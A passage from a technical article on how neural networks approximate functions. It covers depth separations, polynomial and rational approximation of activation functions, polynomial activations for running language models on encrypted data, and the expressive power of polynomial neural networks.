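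*Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?* (2016) reached similar conclusions at almost the same time. According to Yarotsky, its networks contain step units as well as ReLU units, and they also approximate x² with a number of units proportional to log(1/ε).

Extra width can replace some depth. One hidden layer with 2^k units can compute the sawtooth g_k without k compositions. *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions* (2020) uses this to approximate x² with L layers of width 3N and an error of order N^(−L). Doubling the width then divides the error by about 2^L, so widening a deeper network reduces its error by a larger factor.

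### From squares to products and polynomials

The identity that turned sigmoid squares into products works here too. For x and y between −1 and 1,

xy ≈ f_m(|x + y|/2) − f_m(|x − y|/2).

Each term is too high by at most 1/4^(m+1), so the difference is off by no more than that in either direction. Computing the absolute values takes one more layer, for a total of m + 1 hidden layers and 6m + 2 units. For an error below one millionth, ten hidden layers and 56 units are enough.

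If x or y is 0, the two terms cancel and the output is exactly 0. Yarotsky's own gate, which combines three squares, has the same property. (The printed formula for that gate has a factor of M²/8 where it should have 2M².) An exact zero is useful when one factor acts as a switch, because a switch at 0 removes the other factor completely.

To multiply more than two numbers, the network multiplies them in pairs, as with sigmoid gates. Every gate's output stays between −1 and 1, so it can go straight into the next gate. If both factors are off by at most δ and the gate adds an error of at most η, the product is off by at most 2δ + η. After r rounds, the total error is at most (2^r − 1)η.

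For 32 numbers and a total error below one millionth, m = 12 is enough. The network then has 2,294 units in 65 layers, compared with 124 units in five layers for sigmoid gates.

For a general polynomial, the network can compute each monomial and add them up in the output layer. The error is at most the largest monomial error times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This sum can be large even when the polynomial is small. For example,

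512x^10 − 1280x^8 + 1120x^6 − 400x^4 + 50x² − 1

stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1, while its coefficients add up to 3,363 in absolute value. Each extra layer per gate divides the gate's error bound by 4, so six extra layers per gate make up for this factor.

Yarotsky points out that for any fixed polynomial, the network's depth and number of units grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). For a polynomial of degree n whose coefficients add up to about 1 in absolute value, the network uses about log₂ n rounds of multiplication, each with about ½log₂(n/ε) layers. Computing the monomials in parallel adds units but not depth, and a general polynomial of degree 3 on the 784-pixel image from earlier has about 81 million monomials.

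### Telgarsky's separation between deep and shallow networks

The tooth function comes from *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (Telgarsky, 2015), which uses it to prove that some small deep networks have no small shallow equivalent. The proof relies on counting the straight pieces in a function's graph. If two functions of one variable have p and q pieces, their sum has at most p + q pieces, but their composition can have as many as pq. Widening a layer puts more functions into a sum, while adding a layer composes functions. A network with L hidden layers of m ReLU units therefore has at most (2m)^L pieces.

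The 2^k evenly spaced points x = i/2^k, for i from 0 to 2^k − 1, can be labeled 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The sawtooth g_k equals the label at every point, and a network with k hidden layers of two units each computes g_k. Since every layer applies the same function, a recurrent network, which reuses one set of weights at each step, can compute g_k with a fixed number of weights.

Suppose a function has t straight pieces, and we assign the label 1 where its output is at least 1/2 and 0 elsewhere. This gives at most 2t intervals, each with a constant label. At most 4t of the points lie in intervals that contain only one or two points. In each remaining interval the true labels alternate, so at least a third of the points there have the wrong label. The share of wrong labels is therefore at least (2^k − 4t)/(3·2^k), which is at least 1/6 if t ≤ 2^(k−3).

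With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 points, and the deep network labels all of them correctly with 40 units. A network with one hidden layer and fewer than 131,072 units mislabels at least a sixth of them. A network with three hidden layers of 25 units each also mislabels at least a sixth, although it has nearly twice as many units as the deep one.

*Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) extended this to the average error over a cube of inputs, and to shallow networks whose units take maxima or compute piecewise polynomials. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units differs by at least 1/64 on average from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units. The theorem shows a saving in units only for k ≥ 13, because 3k³ + 12 is larger than 2^k for smaller k. At k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, and every 20-layer ReLU network with up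 to 1,048,576 units differs from it by at least 1/64 on average.

These targets are unusual functions that oscillate extremely fast. Telgarsky acknowledged in 2015 that the result covers only a countable family of functions, far short of all continuous functions. Yarotsky's result about x² matters partly because it shows that depth helps with a very ordinary function.

Randomly initialised deep networks do not usually have exponentially many pieces. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* compares two such networks with two inputs, one with two hidden layers of ten units each and 114 linear regions, and the other with five hidden layers of five units each and 110. The book also proves that, with random biases, the expected number of pieces along a line grows roughly in proportion to the number of units, up to factors for depth and width, as long as the slopes inside the network stay bounded.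 The sawtooth doesn't meet this condition, because its slope doubles with every layer.

Doubling the number of pieces also requires each layer's output to cross the next layer's kink on every piece. If the tooth peaked at 0.49 instead of 1, its output would never reach the next kink at 1/2, and a network built from it would have only two straight pieces, however deep it was.

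## How well can a polynomial imitate an activation function?

A polynomial of degree 7 can stay within 0.002 of the sigmoid between −4 and 4. For ReLU on the same interval, the best polynomial of degree 7 has an error of about 0.09. Both polynomials soon become useless outside the interval because every non-constant polynomial grows without bound.

### The sigmoid's Taylor series

At 0, the sigmoid has the Taylor series

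σ(x) = 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480 − 17x⁷/80640 + …

At x = 1, the terms shown add up to 0.73104, and the true value is 0.73106. At x = 4, the true value is 0.982, but the partial sums are 1.5, 0.17, 2.3 and −1.15, and adding more terms increases the error.

The sigmoid is perfectly smooth at 4 and everywhere else on the real line. The trouble comes from its poles in the complex plane, at the odd multiples of iπ. An expansion that Li, Wu and Miao (2026), in *SPA*, use for SiLU shows how these poles affect real inputs. Dividing it by x gives

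σ(x) = 1/2 + 2x/(x² + π²) + 2x/(x² + 9π²) + 2x/(x² + 25π²) + …

This formula holds for every real x. To get a Taylor series from it, we have to expand each fraction in powers of x, and the first one becomes

2x/(x² + π²) = (2x/π²)(1 − x²/π² + x⁴/π⁴ − …).

The bracket is a geometric series that converges only when |x| is below π, so the sigmoid's series has a radius of convergence of π. The first fraction accounts for almost all of each later coefficient. Its x⁷ coefficient is −2/π⁸, which agrees with the sigmoid's coefficient of −17/80640 to within 0.02%.

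Since tanh x = 2σ(2x) − 1, the radius for tanh is π/2, or about 1.57. SiLU has the same radius as the sigmoid. GELU has no poles if Φ is computed exactly, so its Taylor series converges for every x, but at x = 5 the terms grow to about 12,600 before shrinking.

None of this affects the networks that compute x² and xy with sigmoid units, because they keep the variable part of each unit's input tiny.

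### Chebyshev approximation and Bernstein ellipses

Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that polynomials can approximate the sigmoid on [−4, 4], even though its Taylor polynomials at 0 fail there. Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T_k(cos θ) = cos(kθ), are a good way to find such approximations. The first four are 1, t, 2t² − 1 and 4t³ − 3t. Every Chebyshev polynomial stays between −1 and 1 when t does.

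With t = x/4, we can write the sigmoid as c_0 + c_1T_1(t) + c_2T_2(t) + … and stop at the desired degree. The result is close to the best polynomial of that degree.

| Degree | Taylor polynomial at x = 4 (true value 0.982) | Largest error of the Chebyshev approximation from −4 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.027 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.0064 |
| 7 | −1.15 | 0.0015 |
| 15 | −13.8 | 0.000005 |

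The error falls about 4.2-fold from one odd degree to the next, or 2.06-fold per degree. (Even powers don't help, because σ(x) − 1/2 is an odd function.)

The poles determine this rate too. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford use the substitution t = (z + 1/z)/2. As z moves around the circle |z| = 1, t moves back and forth between −1 and 1. On a larger circle |z| = ρ, t traces an ellipse around that interval, called a Bernstein ellipse. The substitution turns T_k(t) into (z^k + z^(−k))/2, so a Chebyshev series in t becomes a series in powers of z and 1/z. That series converges as long as the ellipse contains no pole.

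Let E_n(f) be the smallest uniform error that any polynomial of degree at most n achieves. Attali (2026), in *Analytic Regularity and Approximation Limits of Coefficient-Constrained Shallow Networks*, states the standard bound: if f is analytic on and inside the ellipse with parameter ρ, and |f| is at most M there, then

E_n(f) ≤ C·M·ρ^(−n),

where C depends only on ρ. In our example, the nearest poles are at t = ±iπ/4. The ellipse extends (ρ − 1/ρ)/2 above the interval, so it reaches them when

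ρ = π/4 + √(1 + π²/16) ≈ 2.06.

A Taylor series converges inside a disc, and any disc centred at 0 that includes the point 4 also contains the poles at ±iπ. An ellipse around the interval can be thin enough to exclude these poles, no matter how long the interval is.

Longer intervals need higher-degree polynomials, though. On the interval from −R to R, π/R replaces π/4 in the formula for ρ, giving 1.17 for R = 20 and 1.03 for R = 100. Each further decimal digit of accuracy requires raising the degree by about 3 for R = 4, 15 for R = 20 and 73 for R = 100. For large R, the necessary degree is roughly proportional to R.

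Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, check that such an ellipse exists around every finite interval for tanh, sigmoid, GELU and softplus, which is log(1 + e^x). They also warn that raising the polynomial's degree can increase the error outside the interval. The degree-7 Chebyshev approximation in the table, for example, gives about −18.5 at x = 8, where the sigmoid is 0.9997.

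Li and colleagues note that GELU's approximation error eventually falls faster than any geometric rate because GELU has no poles, but that this doesn't determine which function is easier to approximate at a particular degree. In their tests on the interval from −20 to 20, SiLU needed a polynomial of degree 46 to bring the error below 0.001, while GELU needed degree 62. GELU probably needed the higher degree because it bends more sharply near zero.

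### ReLU's corner

No Bernstein ellipse is available for ReLU, because the corner at 0 lies on the interval itself. Since

ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2

and x/2 is already a polynomial, the best error for ReLU is half the best error for |x| at every degree from 1 upwards. For example, x² + 1/8 is within 1/8 of |x| on the interval from −1 to 1, so x/2 + x²/2 + 1/16 is within 1/16 of ReLU. No quadratic does better.

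*Rational approximation of the absolute value function from measurements* (2020) traces the general question to Charles-Jean de la Vallée-Poussin, who asked in 1908 how well polynomials can approximate |x|. Let E_n(|x|) be the smallest maximum error that a polynomial of degree at most n can achieve on the interval from −1 to 1. Sergei Bernstein proved that n·E_n(|x|) approaches a constant between 0.278 and 0.286. He guessed that the constant was 1/(2√π) = 0.28209…, but later computation gave 0.28017, as *Extremal Polynomials and Entire Functions of Exponential Type* (2018) recounts. Because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, its best error on the same interval is half that of |x|, or about 0.14/n.

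The Chebyshev coefficients of the sigmoid fall geometrically, while the kth coefficient of |x| falls only like 1/k². At x = 0, the terms omitted from a degree-n approximation of |x| all have the same sign, so they add up to an error of order 1/n. Reducing this error tenfold therefore requires ten times the degree. Stretching the interval from [−1, 1] to [−R, R] multiplies the error by R.

ReLU networks can approximate polynomials far more efficiently than polynomials can approximate ReLU networks. A ReLU network with 26 units can approximate x² to within one millionth, but a polynomial needs a degree of about 140,000 to approximate a single ReLU unit equally well.

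### Rational functions do much better

A rational function is one polynomial divided by another. In 1964 Donald Newman showed that a rational function of degree n can approximate |x| on the interval from −1 to 1 to within 3e^(−√n). (The degree is the larger of the degrees of the two polynomials.)

Newman's construction starts from the polynomial

N(x) = (x + a)(x + a²)…(x + a^(n−1)), with a = e^(−1/√n).

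For positive x, the ratio N(−x)/N(x) is a product of factors (a^i − x)/(a^i + x), each smaller than 1 in absolute value. The numbers a^i crowd towards 0, so unless x is extremely small, enough of them are close to it to make the product tiny. The quotient

(N(x) − N(−x))/(N(x) + N(−x))

is then close to 1 for positive x and close to −1 for negative x. Multiplying it by x gives approximately |x|. When x is extremely small, the quotient may be inaccurate, but multiplying by x makes the error small anyway.

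Stahl's *Best uniform rational approximation of x^α* gives exact asymptotic error rates for rational approximations to powers of x. Substituting x² into the square root gives |x|, for which the rate is 8e^(−π√n). The error for ReLU is half that.

| Error for ReLU from −1 to 1 | Polynomial degree, about | Rational degree, about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 1,400 | 12 |
| 0.000001 | 140,000 | 24 |

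In *Neural networks and rational functions*, Telgarsky (2017) extended the comparison from one unit to whole networks. If the number of layers is fixed and the weights are bounded, a rational function can approximate a ReLU network to within ε with a degree that grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Conversely, ReLU networks whose size grows similarly slowly can approximate rational functions whose denominators stay away from zero.

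The second result depends on computing 1/x. A network can approximate 1/x by adding up the first terms of 1 + (1 − x) + (1 − x)² + …, but this series converges slowly when x is small. Telgarsky's network therefore computes 1/x as c/(cx) for several values of c and switches to one for which cx is not small. ReLU networks and rational functions can switch between formulas efficiently in this way. Polynomials can't, because ReLU is itself a switch between 0 and x, which they can't approximate efficiently.

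The first result can require a much higher degree for deep networks. Adding two fractions multiplies their denominators, so the degree of a single rational function that approximates a network with k layers of m units can grow like m^k. For some networks, this growth is unavoidable. A network of 40 layers, with at most two units each, can produce a sawtooth that crosses the height 1/2 about a million times. A rational function p/q equals 1/2 only where 2p − q = 0, and a polynomial with few terms has few positive roots. Every rational function with at most 262,144 terms therefore differs from this sawtooth by at least 1/64 on average.

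The growth disappears if we keep the layers and replace each ReLU separately with a low-degree rational function. Composing such functions also approximates a single ReLU efficiently. *Rational neural networks* (2020) shows that a network of rational units needs on the order of log log(1/ε) units to approximate a ReLU to within an error of ε.

### Hermite expansions: small average error

The best polynomial for the worst case may not be the best one on average. Suppose the input X of a unit follows the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The natural building blocks are then the Hermite polynomials

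1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x, …

The Hermite polynomials are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different ones averages to zero over the distribution of X. To find the coefficient of the k-th polynomial, we average σ(X) times that polynomial and divide by k!. Cutting off the expansion at degree n gives the polynomial of degree at most n with the smallest average squared error. Raising the degree leaves the earlier Hermite coefficients unchanged, although the coefficients of the ordinary powers of x shift.

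For ReLU, the expansion begins

0.399 + 0.5x + 0.199(x² − 1) + 0·(x³ − 3x) + …

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, obtain linear coefficients from Stein's lemma, which shows that the slope of the best linear fit equals the average slope of the activation function. ReLU has slope 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half, so the answer is 0.5. (They use such formulas to approximate whole trained networks.)

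The output of the ReLU unit has a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The linear term contributes 0.5² = 0.25 of this, so the best linear fit explains 73% of the variance. The quadratic term contributes another 0.199² × 2, or about 0.080, because x² − 1 has variance 2. The best quadratic fit therefore explains 97%.

The quadratic is 0.199 + 0.5x + 0.199x². At x = −5 it gives 2.69 instead of 0, and farther out the error grows without bound, like x². But when inputs follow a standard normal distribution, fewer than one in a million lies more than 5 away from zero. About 95% lie between −2 and 2, where the error is never above 0.2. The average squared error is therefore only 0.011.

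ReLU's kink still slows improvement at higher degrees. The unexplained share of the variance falls from 3.3% at degree 2 to 1.4% at degree 4 and 0.8% at degree 6. All these figures assume the input is centred on the kink. With a large positive bias, ReLU is a straight line for almost all inputs, so a linear fit explains nearly all the variance.

### Running networks on encrypted data

The main practical reason to replace activation functions with polynomials is homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute with data it cannot read. A hospital, for example, could encrypt a scan, have a company's network classify it, and decrypt the answer itself. CKKS, the scheme commonly used for neural networks, can add and multiply encrypted numbers. It cannot directly compute an exponential, divide, or test whether a number is positive, so it cannot directly evaluate sigmoid or ReLU.

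The degree matters because encrypted numbers allow only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server must run a slow refresh called bootstrapping. A polynomial of degree n needs at least log₂ n of these multiplications. *MOAI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping took about three-quarters of the running time when BERT-base ran on encrypted text. Evaluating the GELU polynomials took only about 1%, but it used up seven of the available levels of multiplication in every layer.

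Division here requires repeated multiplication, so rational functions lose much of their advantage. This also makes softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights, harder to approximate than a one-variable activation function. *CGF-Softmax* (2026) attributes the difficulty of softmax to its many inputs, the wide range of its exponentials and the division, and proposes a reformulation that avoids the division. Zhang and colleagues kept the division and needed at least ten rounds of an iterative method to make it accurate enough.

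Three groups replaced the activation functions of language models in 2026 without retraining them:

| Model | Function approximated | Degree and input range | Original result | Result with polynomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | tanh, as part of GELU | 23 from −20 to 10 | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | GELU | 22 from −5 to 5; 62 from −20 to 20 | 55.48% | 55.44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SiLU | 14 from −5 to 5; 46 from −20 to 20 | 63.31% | 63.41% |
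| Llama-3-8B | SiLU and parts of other functions | 23 on average for SiLU; range set for each layer | perplexity 12.67 | perplexity 12.79 |

Only the BERT result comes from encrypted inputs. It is for SST-2, which tests whether a model can tell positive reviews from negative ones. On two other language tasks, the encrypted model lost 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues report 2.36 minutes per input on one GPU, averaged over a batch of 256, so the whole batch takes about ten hours. For inputs outside the range, they suggest first applying a cubic that leaves small values almost unchanged and maps large ones back to where tanh is nearly flat.

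Li and colleagues tested Gemma and Llama-3.2 on multiple-choice questions without encryption, and measured the encrypted activation functions separately, which is where the degrees in the table come from. They save work by using the identity SiLU(x) − SiLU(−x) = x, which also holds for GELU. Both functions therefore equal x/2 plus an even function, so only the even part needs approximating, as a polynomial in x². This halves the number of coefficients but doesn't lower the degree in x or the best possible error. On inputs from −5 to 5, their GELU took 1.6 seconds for 32,768 encrypted numbers, compared with 5.2 seconds for Zhang and colleagues' method. Both had errors below 0.00001.

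The changes in accuracy are too small to matter, and Llama's slight gain is probably noise. In the same tests, NEXUS, an earlier and less suitable method that uses separate polynomials for different parts of the range, lowered Gemma's accuracy by three percentage points and produced invalid outputs on 1,609 questions. When Li and colleagues extended NEXUS to the interval from −20 to 20, its largest error was 6.5.

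The result for Llama-3-8B comes from Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built Themis, an open-source system that runs all 32 layers of the model on encrypted text. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79. They measured it without encryption, on only eight passages of 128 tokens. With encryption, processing 128 tokens took 366 seconds on one GPU.

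Fan and colleagues kept the degrees down in two ways. They rotated the model's internal coordinates, which narrows the input ranges by spreading a few very large values over many coordinates. They then set each interval 20% wider than the values they had observed. Li and colleagues cite another system in which range control cut the degree for SiLU from 83 to 31.

They also added random errors to the model to find out how much inaccuracy it tolerates. An error of up to 0.02 in SiLU, about 80 times the usual allowance, was acceptable. This reduced the average degree of the SiLU polynomial per layer from 64 to 23, and perplexity was no worse than with the more accurate polynomials.

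Designers who train a new network can choose an activation function that is easy to approximate. *PRISM* (2025), an encrypted image classifier, uses softplus because ReLU and SiLU had larger maximum errors at the same degree. ReLU's error is larger because the function has a corner at zero. Softplus and SiLU have singularities at the same points, ±iπ, so their errors shrink by similar factors with each added degree. But softplus grows only logarithmically near these points, whereas SiLU has poles there, so softplus has smaller Chebyshev coefficients at high degrees. *PRISM* also widens the input range to [−7, 7] so that the polynomial covers rare values.

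Another option is to train with low-degree polynomials from the start. *AutoPoly-HE* (Elkhatib, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers that learn the coefficients of their own activation polynomials, with degrees from 2 to 6. For ResNet-18, a standard image network, the selection rule gave degree 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and accuracy was 85.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it gave degree 3 and accuracy was 57.5%. The paper gives no results for the same networks with ReLU, but lists two earlier automated methods with accuracies above 92% on CIFAR-10.

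Their activation functions also clip each input to a learned range before applying the polynomial. Clipping is not a polynomial operation, so an encrypted version must approximate it or leave it out. Without clipping, the trained polynomial may receive inputs far outside the learned range. For vision transformers, they avoid most of the problem by running the network unencrypted on the user's side and encrypting only the final classification step.

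## What can networks with polynomial activation functions compute?

A network whose activation function is a polynomial computes a polynomial, and the network's depth limits the degree. Suppose σ has degree r. If the inputs to a layer are polynomials in x of degree at most D, so are their weighted sums, and applying σ to those sums gives polynomials of degree at most rD. The original inputs have degree 1, so a network with L hidden layers computes a polynomial of degree at most r^L. With σ(t) = t², ten hidden layers can reach degree 1,024, even with one unit per layer, since squaring x ten times gives x^1024.

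Extra width does not raise this limit, so these networks are not universal at any fixed depth. For example, cos(513πx) alternates between 1 and −1 at 1,027 evenly spaced points from −1 to 1. A polynomial with an error below 1 at all these points would have to change sign 1,026 times, but a polynomial of degree 1,024 has at most 1,024 roots. A network of squaring units with ten hidden layers therefore has a maximum error of at least 1 on this function, whatever its width, which is no better than always outputting 0.

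### Narrow networks of unlimited depth

Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, fixed the width and left the depth unlimited. They proved that networks with n inputs, m outputs and n + m + 2 units in every hidden layer are universal if σ

- is continuous,
- is not a straight line, and
- has a continuous, nonzero derivative at some point.

Every polynomial of degree 2 or more meets these conditions. A width of n + m + 1 is enough if σ is not a polynomial, or is a polynomial with a point where the first derivative is zero and the second is not. For example, x² has such a point at 0, but x³ has none.

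The square-root iteration from the proof of Stone's theorem shows how depth can replace width. With t = x² and v = 1 − w, the iteration becomes

v ← (v² + 1 − t)/2, starting from v = 1,

and 1 − v approaches |x| on the interval from −1 to 1. After the first layer has computed t, each layer needs one unit to square v and another to carry t forward. The second unit can also be a squaring unit, because [(1 + ht)² − 1]/(2h) = t + ht²/2, which is close to t when h is small. A network of width 2 can therefore approximate |x| as closely as we like.

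This uses a much higher degree than necessary. With 55 hidden layers, the error is about 0.01 and the degree is 2^55, or about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, while a polynomial of degree 28 can do equally well.

For a general target function, Kidger and Lyons first approximate the function with polynomials, using the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. They treat the units in each layer like the registers of a computer, with n holding the inputs, m holding the outputs built so far, and the rest doing the computation. The network can compute a product from two squares, as in the sigmoid and ReLU constructions, so it can build each monomial one factor at a time and add it to an output.

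One squaring per layer is enough, because a layer that squares n + m + 1 numbers can be replaced by n + m + 1 layers, each of which squares one number and passes on the others. If σ is some other polynomial, the three-unit formula that sigmoid networks use for x² still works, but it takes only two units because the next layer's biases can supply the constant term. The other n + m numbers need one unit each, so each layer needs n + m + 2 units in total.

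The last output is harder, because no unit is free to hold a running sum while the network works on the next monomial. Kidger and Lyons avoid the sum by nesting the monomials. For three of them,

p + q + s = p(1 + (q/p)(1 + s/q)),

which the network can compute from the inside out as a single chain. This requires division, and they obtain 1/x for x between 0 and 2 from the product (2 − x)(1 + (1 − x)²)(1 + (1 − x)⁴)⋯, which again needs only squares and multiplication. One more unit per layer would make the division unnecessary, and they acknowledge "a heavy price in depth" for saving it. They don't work out how the depth grows as the error shrinks.

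The rule that σ must not be a polynomial therefore applies only to networks of bounded depth. If depth is unlimited, σ only has to be nonlinear and meet the mild condition on its derivative.

### Counting weights against coefficients

A deep polynomial network can reach a very high degree, but it can compute only a tiny share of the polynomials of that degree. For example, a network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of ten squaring units each can reach degree 1,024 with 1,031 weights and biases, while a general polynomial of that degree in two variables has 525,825 coefficients. The polynomials the network can compute form a curved set of at most 1,031 dimensions inside a space of 525,825 dimensions. If we pick the coefficients at random from a normal distribution, the probability that the network can compute the resulting polynomial is zero.

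A network can have more weights than its outputs have coefficients and still be unable to compute every polynomial. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Kileel, Trager and Bruna, 2019) gives an example with two inputs, one hidden layer of two squaring units, three outputs and no biases. The network has 4 + 6 = 10 weights. Each output is a quadratic ax_1² + bx_1x_2 + cx_2², so the three outputs have nine coefficients. But all three are linear combinations of the same two squares, so they are always linearly dependent. For instance, the network can't output x_1², x_1x_2 and x_2² together. This constraint reduces the dimension of the set of outputs it can compute from nine to eight.

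The ten weights give only eight dimensions because each hidden unit has one redundant weight. We can double a unit's input weights and divide its output weights by four without changing the function. In general, the dimension is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units, and it can't exceed the number of coefficients. The smaller of these two numbers is called the expected dimension.

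The actual dimension can be lower. With three inputs, two squaring units and one output, the expected dimension is 6 but the true one is 5, because

u² + v² = [(u + v)² + (u − v)²]/2

gives a further way to change the weights without changing the function. Cubes have no such identity, and with cubing units the dimension is 6.

For one hidden layer and one output, a 1995 theorem by Alexander and Hirschowitz gives the dimension in every case. Apart from squares, there are only four exceptions. One is a layer of five units that compute fourth powers of combinations of three inputs. The expected dimension and the number of coefficients are both 15, yet the outputs form a set of dimension 14. (Another exception has 14 units and five inputs. Kileel and colleagues print 15 units.)

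Kileel and colleagues later showed, assuming an algebraic conjecture, that a deep network whose hidden layers all have at least two units reaches the expected dimension once the degree of σ is high enough. *Activation degree thresholds and expressiveness of polynomial neural networks* (2024) proved this without the conjecture and also showed that degree 2 is enough if all layers have the same width.

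*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) lowered the required degree for a layer of width d to 2d − 1, from an earlier bound that grew with d². The new bound is still degree 199 for a layer of 100 units, far higher than anything people use. The paper's result for networks that never widen from one layer to the next is more practical. Squared activations are enough if such a network has at least two outputs, and a network with one output needs a cubic activation only in its last hidden layer. Both results come from a theorem that reduces the deep case to pairs of neighbouring layers.

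*The Alexander-Hirschowitz theorem for neurovarieties* (Massarenti and Mella, 2025) gives an independent proof of the 2d − 1 bound. It also shows that, with two or more outputs, for almost every choice of weights, the function the network computes determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling the hidden units. *Polynomial Residual Networks are Generically Identifiable* (2026) studies the same question for residual networks.

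### How wide must a network be to fill the space?

A network "fills" the space of polynomials if its set has as many dimensions as there are coefficients. Dao and Rodriguez (2026), in *Minimal Filling Architectures for Polynomial Neural Networks*, found the smallest widths that achieve this for squaring units with two inputs, one output and no biases:

| Hidden layers | Degree | Coefficients | Smallest hidden widths |
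|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2, 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 3, 3, 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 17 | 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 33 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 2 |
| 6 | 64 | 65 | 13 possibilities, including 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 |

A network whose first layer has two units can no longer fill the space of degree-D polynomials once D reaches 8. The later layers depend on the input only through two squares, u² and v², so the output is a polynomial of degree D/2 in them, with D/2 + 1 coefficients. The first layer adds four weights, two of them redundant. The set of possible outputs therefore has at most D/2 + 3 dimensions, fewer than the full space's D + 1 when D is above 4. Kileel and colleagues proved more generally that, with d inputs, a hidden layer of width 2d − 2 prevents a deep enough network from filling the space, however wide the other layers are.

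They also conjectured that the smallest widths always rise and then fall. The widths 3, 4, 5, 4, 6, 4 disprove this because they narrow in the middle and then widen again. Dao and Rodriguez checked by computer that this network fills all 65 dimensions, and proved that reducing any of its widths by one loses some of them. The conjecture holds for networks with one or two hidden layers.

A network that fills the space can still miss some polynomials. Two cubing units with two inputs fill the four-dimensional space of cubics, but they can't compute x²y exactly. They can only approach it, as in

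[(x + hy)³ − x³]/(3h) = x²y + hxy² + h²y³/3,

with output weights that grow as h shrinks. Doubling all the hidden widths of a filling network is enough to compute every polynomial in the space.

It isn't clear whether filling the space helps in practice. Kileel and colleagues expect it to make training easier, because if the set of polynomials a network can compute has fewer dimensions than the space around it, some convex loss function has arbitrarily bad local minima on that set. When the data are noisy, Massarenti and Mella usually prefer networks that don't fill the space, because a network that can fit any polynomial can also fit the noise. According to Dao and Rodriguez, nobody has yet directly compared how the smallest filling networks and the largest non-filling ones train.

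### Gated and bilinear layers

Many recent language models already contain layers that multiply. A gated linear unit computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies an activation function φ to one of them, and multiplies the results:

φ(w·x + b)·(v·x + c).

This is called SwiGLU when φ = SiLU and ReGLU when φ = ReLU. Leaving out φ gives a bilinear layer, in which each unit is a product of two linear functions and therefore a quadratic polynomial. Belrose and Rigg report that bilinear layers perform about as well as SwiGLU and ReGLU, and their quadratic form makes them easier to interpret.

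A bilinear unit can compute what a squaring unit computes by multiplying a weighted sum by itself, and two squaring units can be combined to compute what a bilinear unit computes. Stacks of bilinear layers therefore have the same limits as squaring networks. L layers can only compute polynomials of degree at most 2^L, and a network of fixed depth is not a universal approximator, however wide it is.

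Squared ReLU, max(x, 0)², is not a polynomial, because it is 0 for all negative x and the only polynomial with that property is 0 everywhere. One hidden layer of squared ReLU units is therefore universal. It can also compute squares exactly, since max(x, 0)² + max(−x, 0)² = x². Like polynomials, squared ReLU has the drawback of growing faster than linearly.

### Why deep polynomial networks are hard to train

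Repeated squaring turns 2 into 2^128 after seven layers, which is too large for single precision. Small differences grow just as quickly. After ten squarings, 1.01 becomes about 27,000 and 0.99 becomes about 0.00003, whereas ten ReLU layers could pass both numbers through unchanged. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives this amplification as a reason to prefer activation functions that grow at most linearly, though it adds that large weights can make gradients explode even with these functions.

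Exact arithmetic would not help, because squaring 3 forty times in a row gives a number with more than 500 billion digits. *Why ReLU?* (2026) studies how hard it is to train deep networks in a model of computation that counts every bit, and finds that networks with polynomial activations differ sharply from those with ReLU. Its hardness results cover every nonlinear polynomial with rational coefficients. These are worst-case results, and one of them uses an unusual measure of error. The paper warns against concluding that exploding gradients are typically this hard to deal with.

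One remedy is to choose the starting weights carefully. Khalfaoui-Hassani and Kesselheim (2025), in *Polynomial, trigonometric, and tropical activations*, used activation functions that are sums of Hermite polynomials with trainable coefficients. They set the initial coefficients so that, for normally distributed inputs, the average square of the activation's output equals the average square of its slope. A single rescaling of the weights then keeps the forward signals and backward gradients at a steady size. This was enough, without clipping any values, to train the image classifier ConvNeXt on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and the language model GPT-2 on web text.

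They take this success as proof that deep networks can be seen as polynomial maps. This is true of a plain feedforward network with their activations, but GPT-2 also contains softmax and a normalisation step that divides by a standard deviation, neither of which is a polynomial.

### Image models without activation functions

*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) introduces image classifiers called PolyNeXt, which replace activation functions with products of two linear functions. The main versions still use division in their normalisation. A fully polynomial version uses fixed averages for normalisation after training, so the finished network only adds and multiplies.

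| Model | Parameters | Activation functions | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 million | yes | 82.1% |
| ConvFormer-S18 | 27 million | yes | 83.0% |
| CPolyNeXt-S | 26 million | no | 83.9% |
| CPolyNeXt-S, fully polynomial | 26 million | no | 82.7% |
| MONet-T, fully polynomial (earlier work) | 10 million | no | 77.7% |

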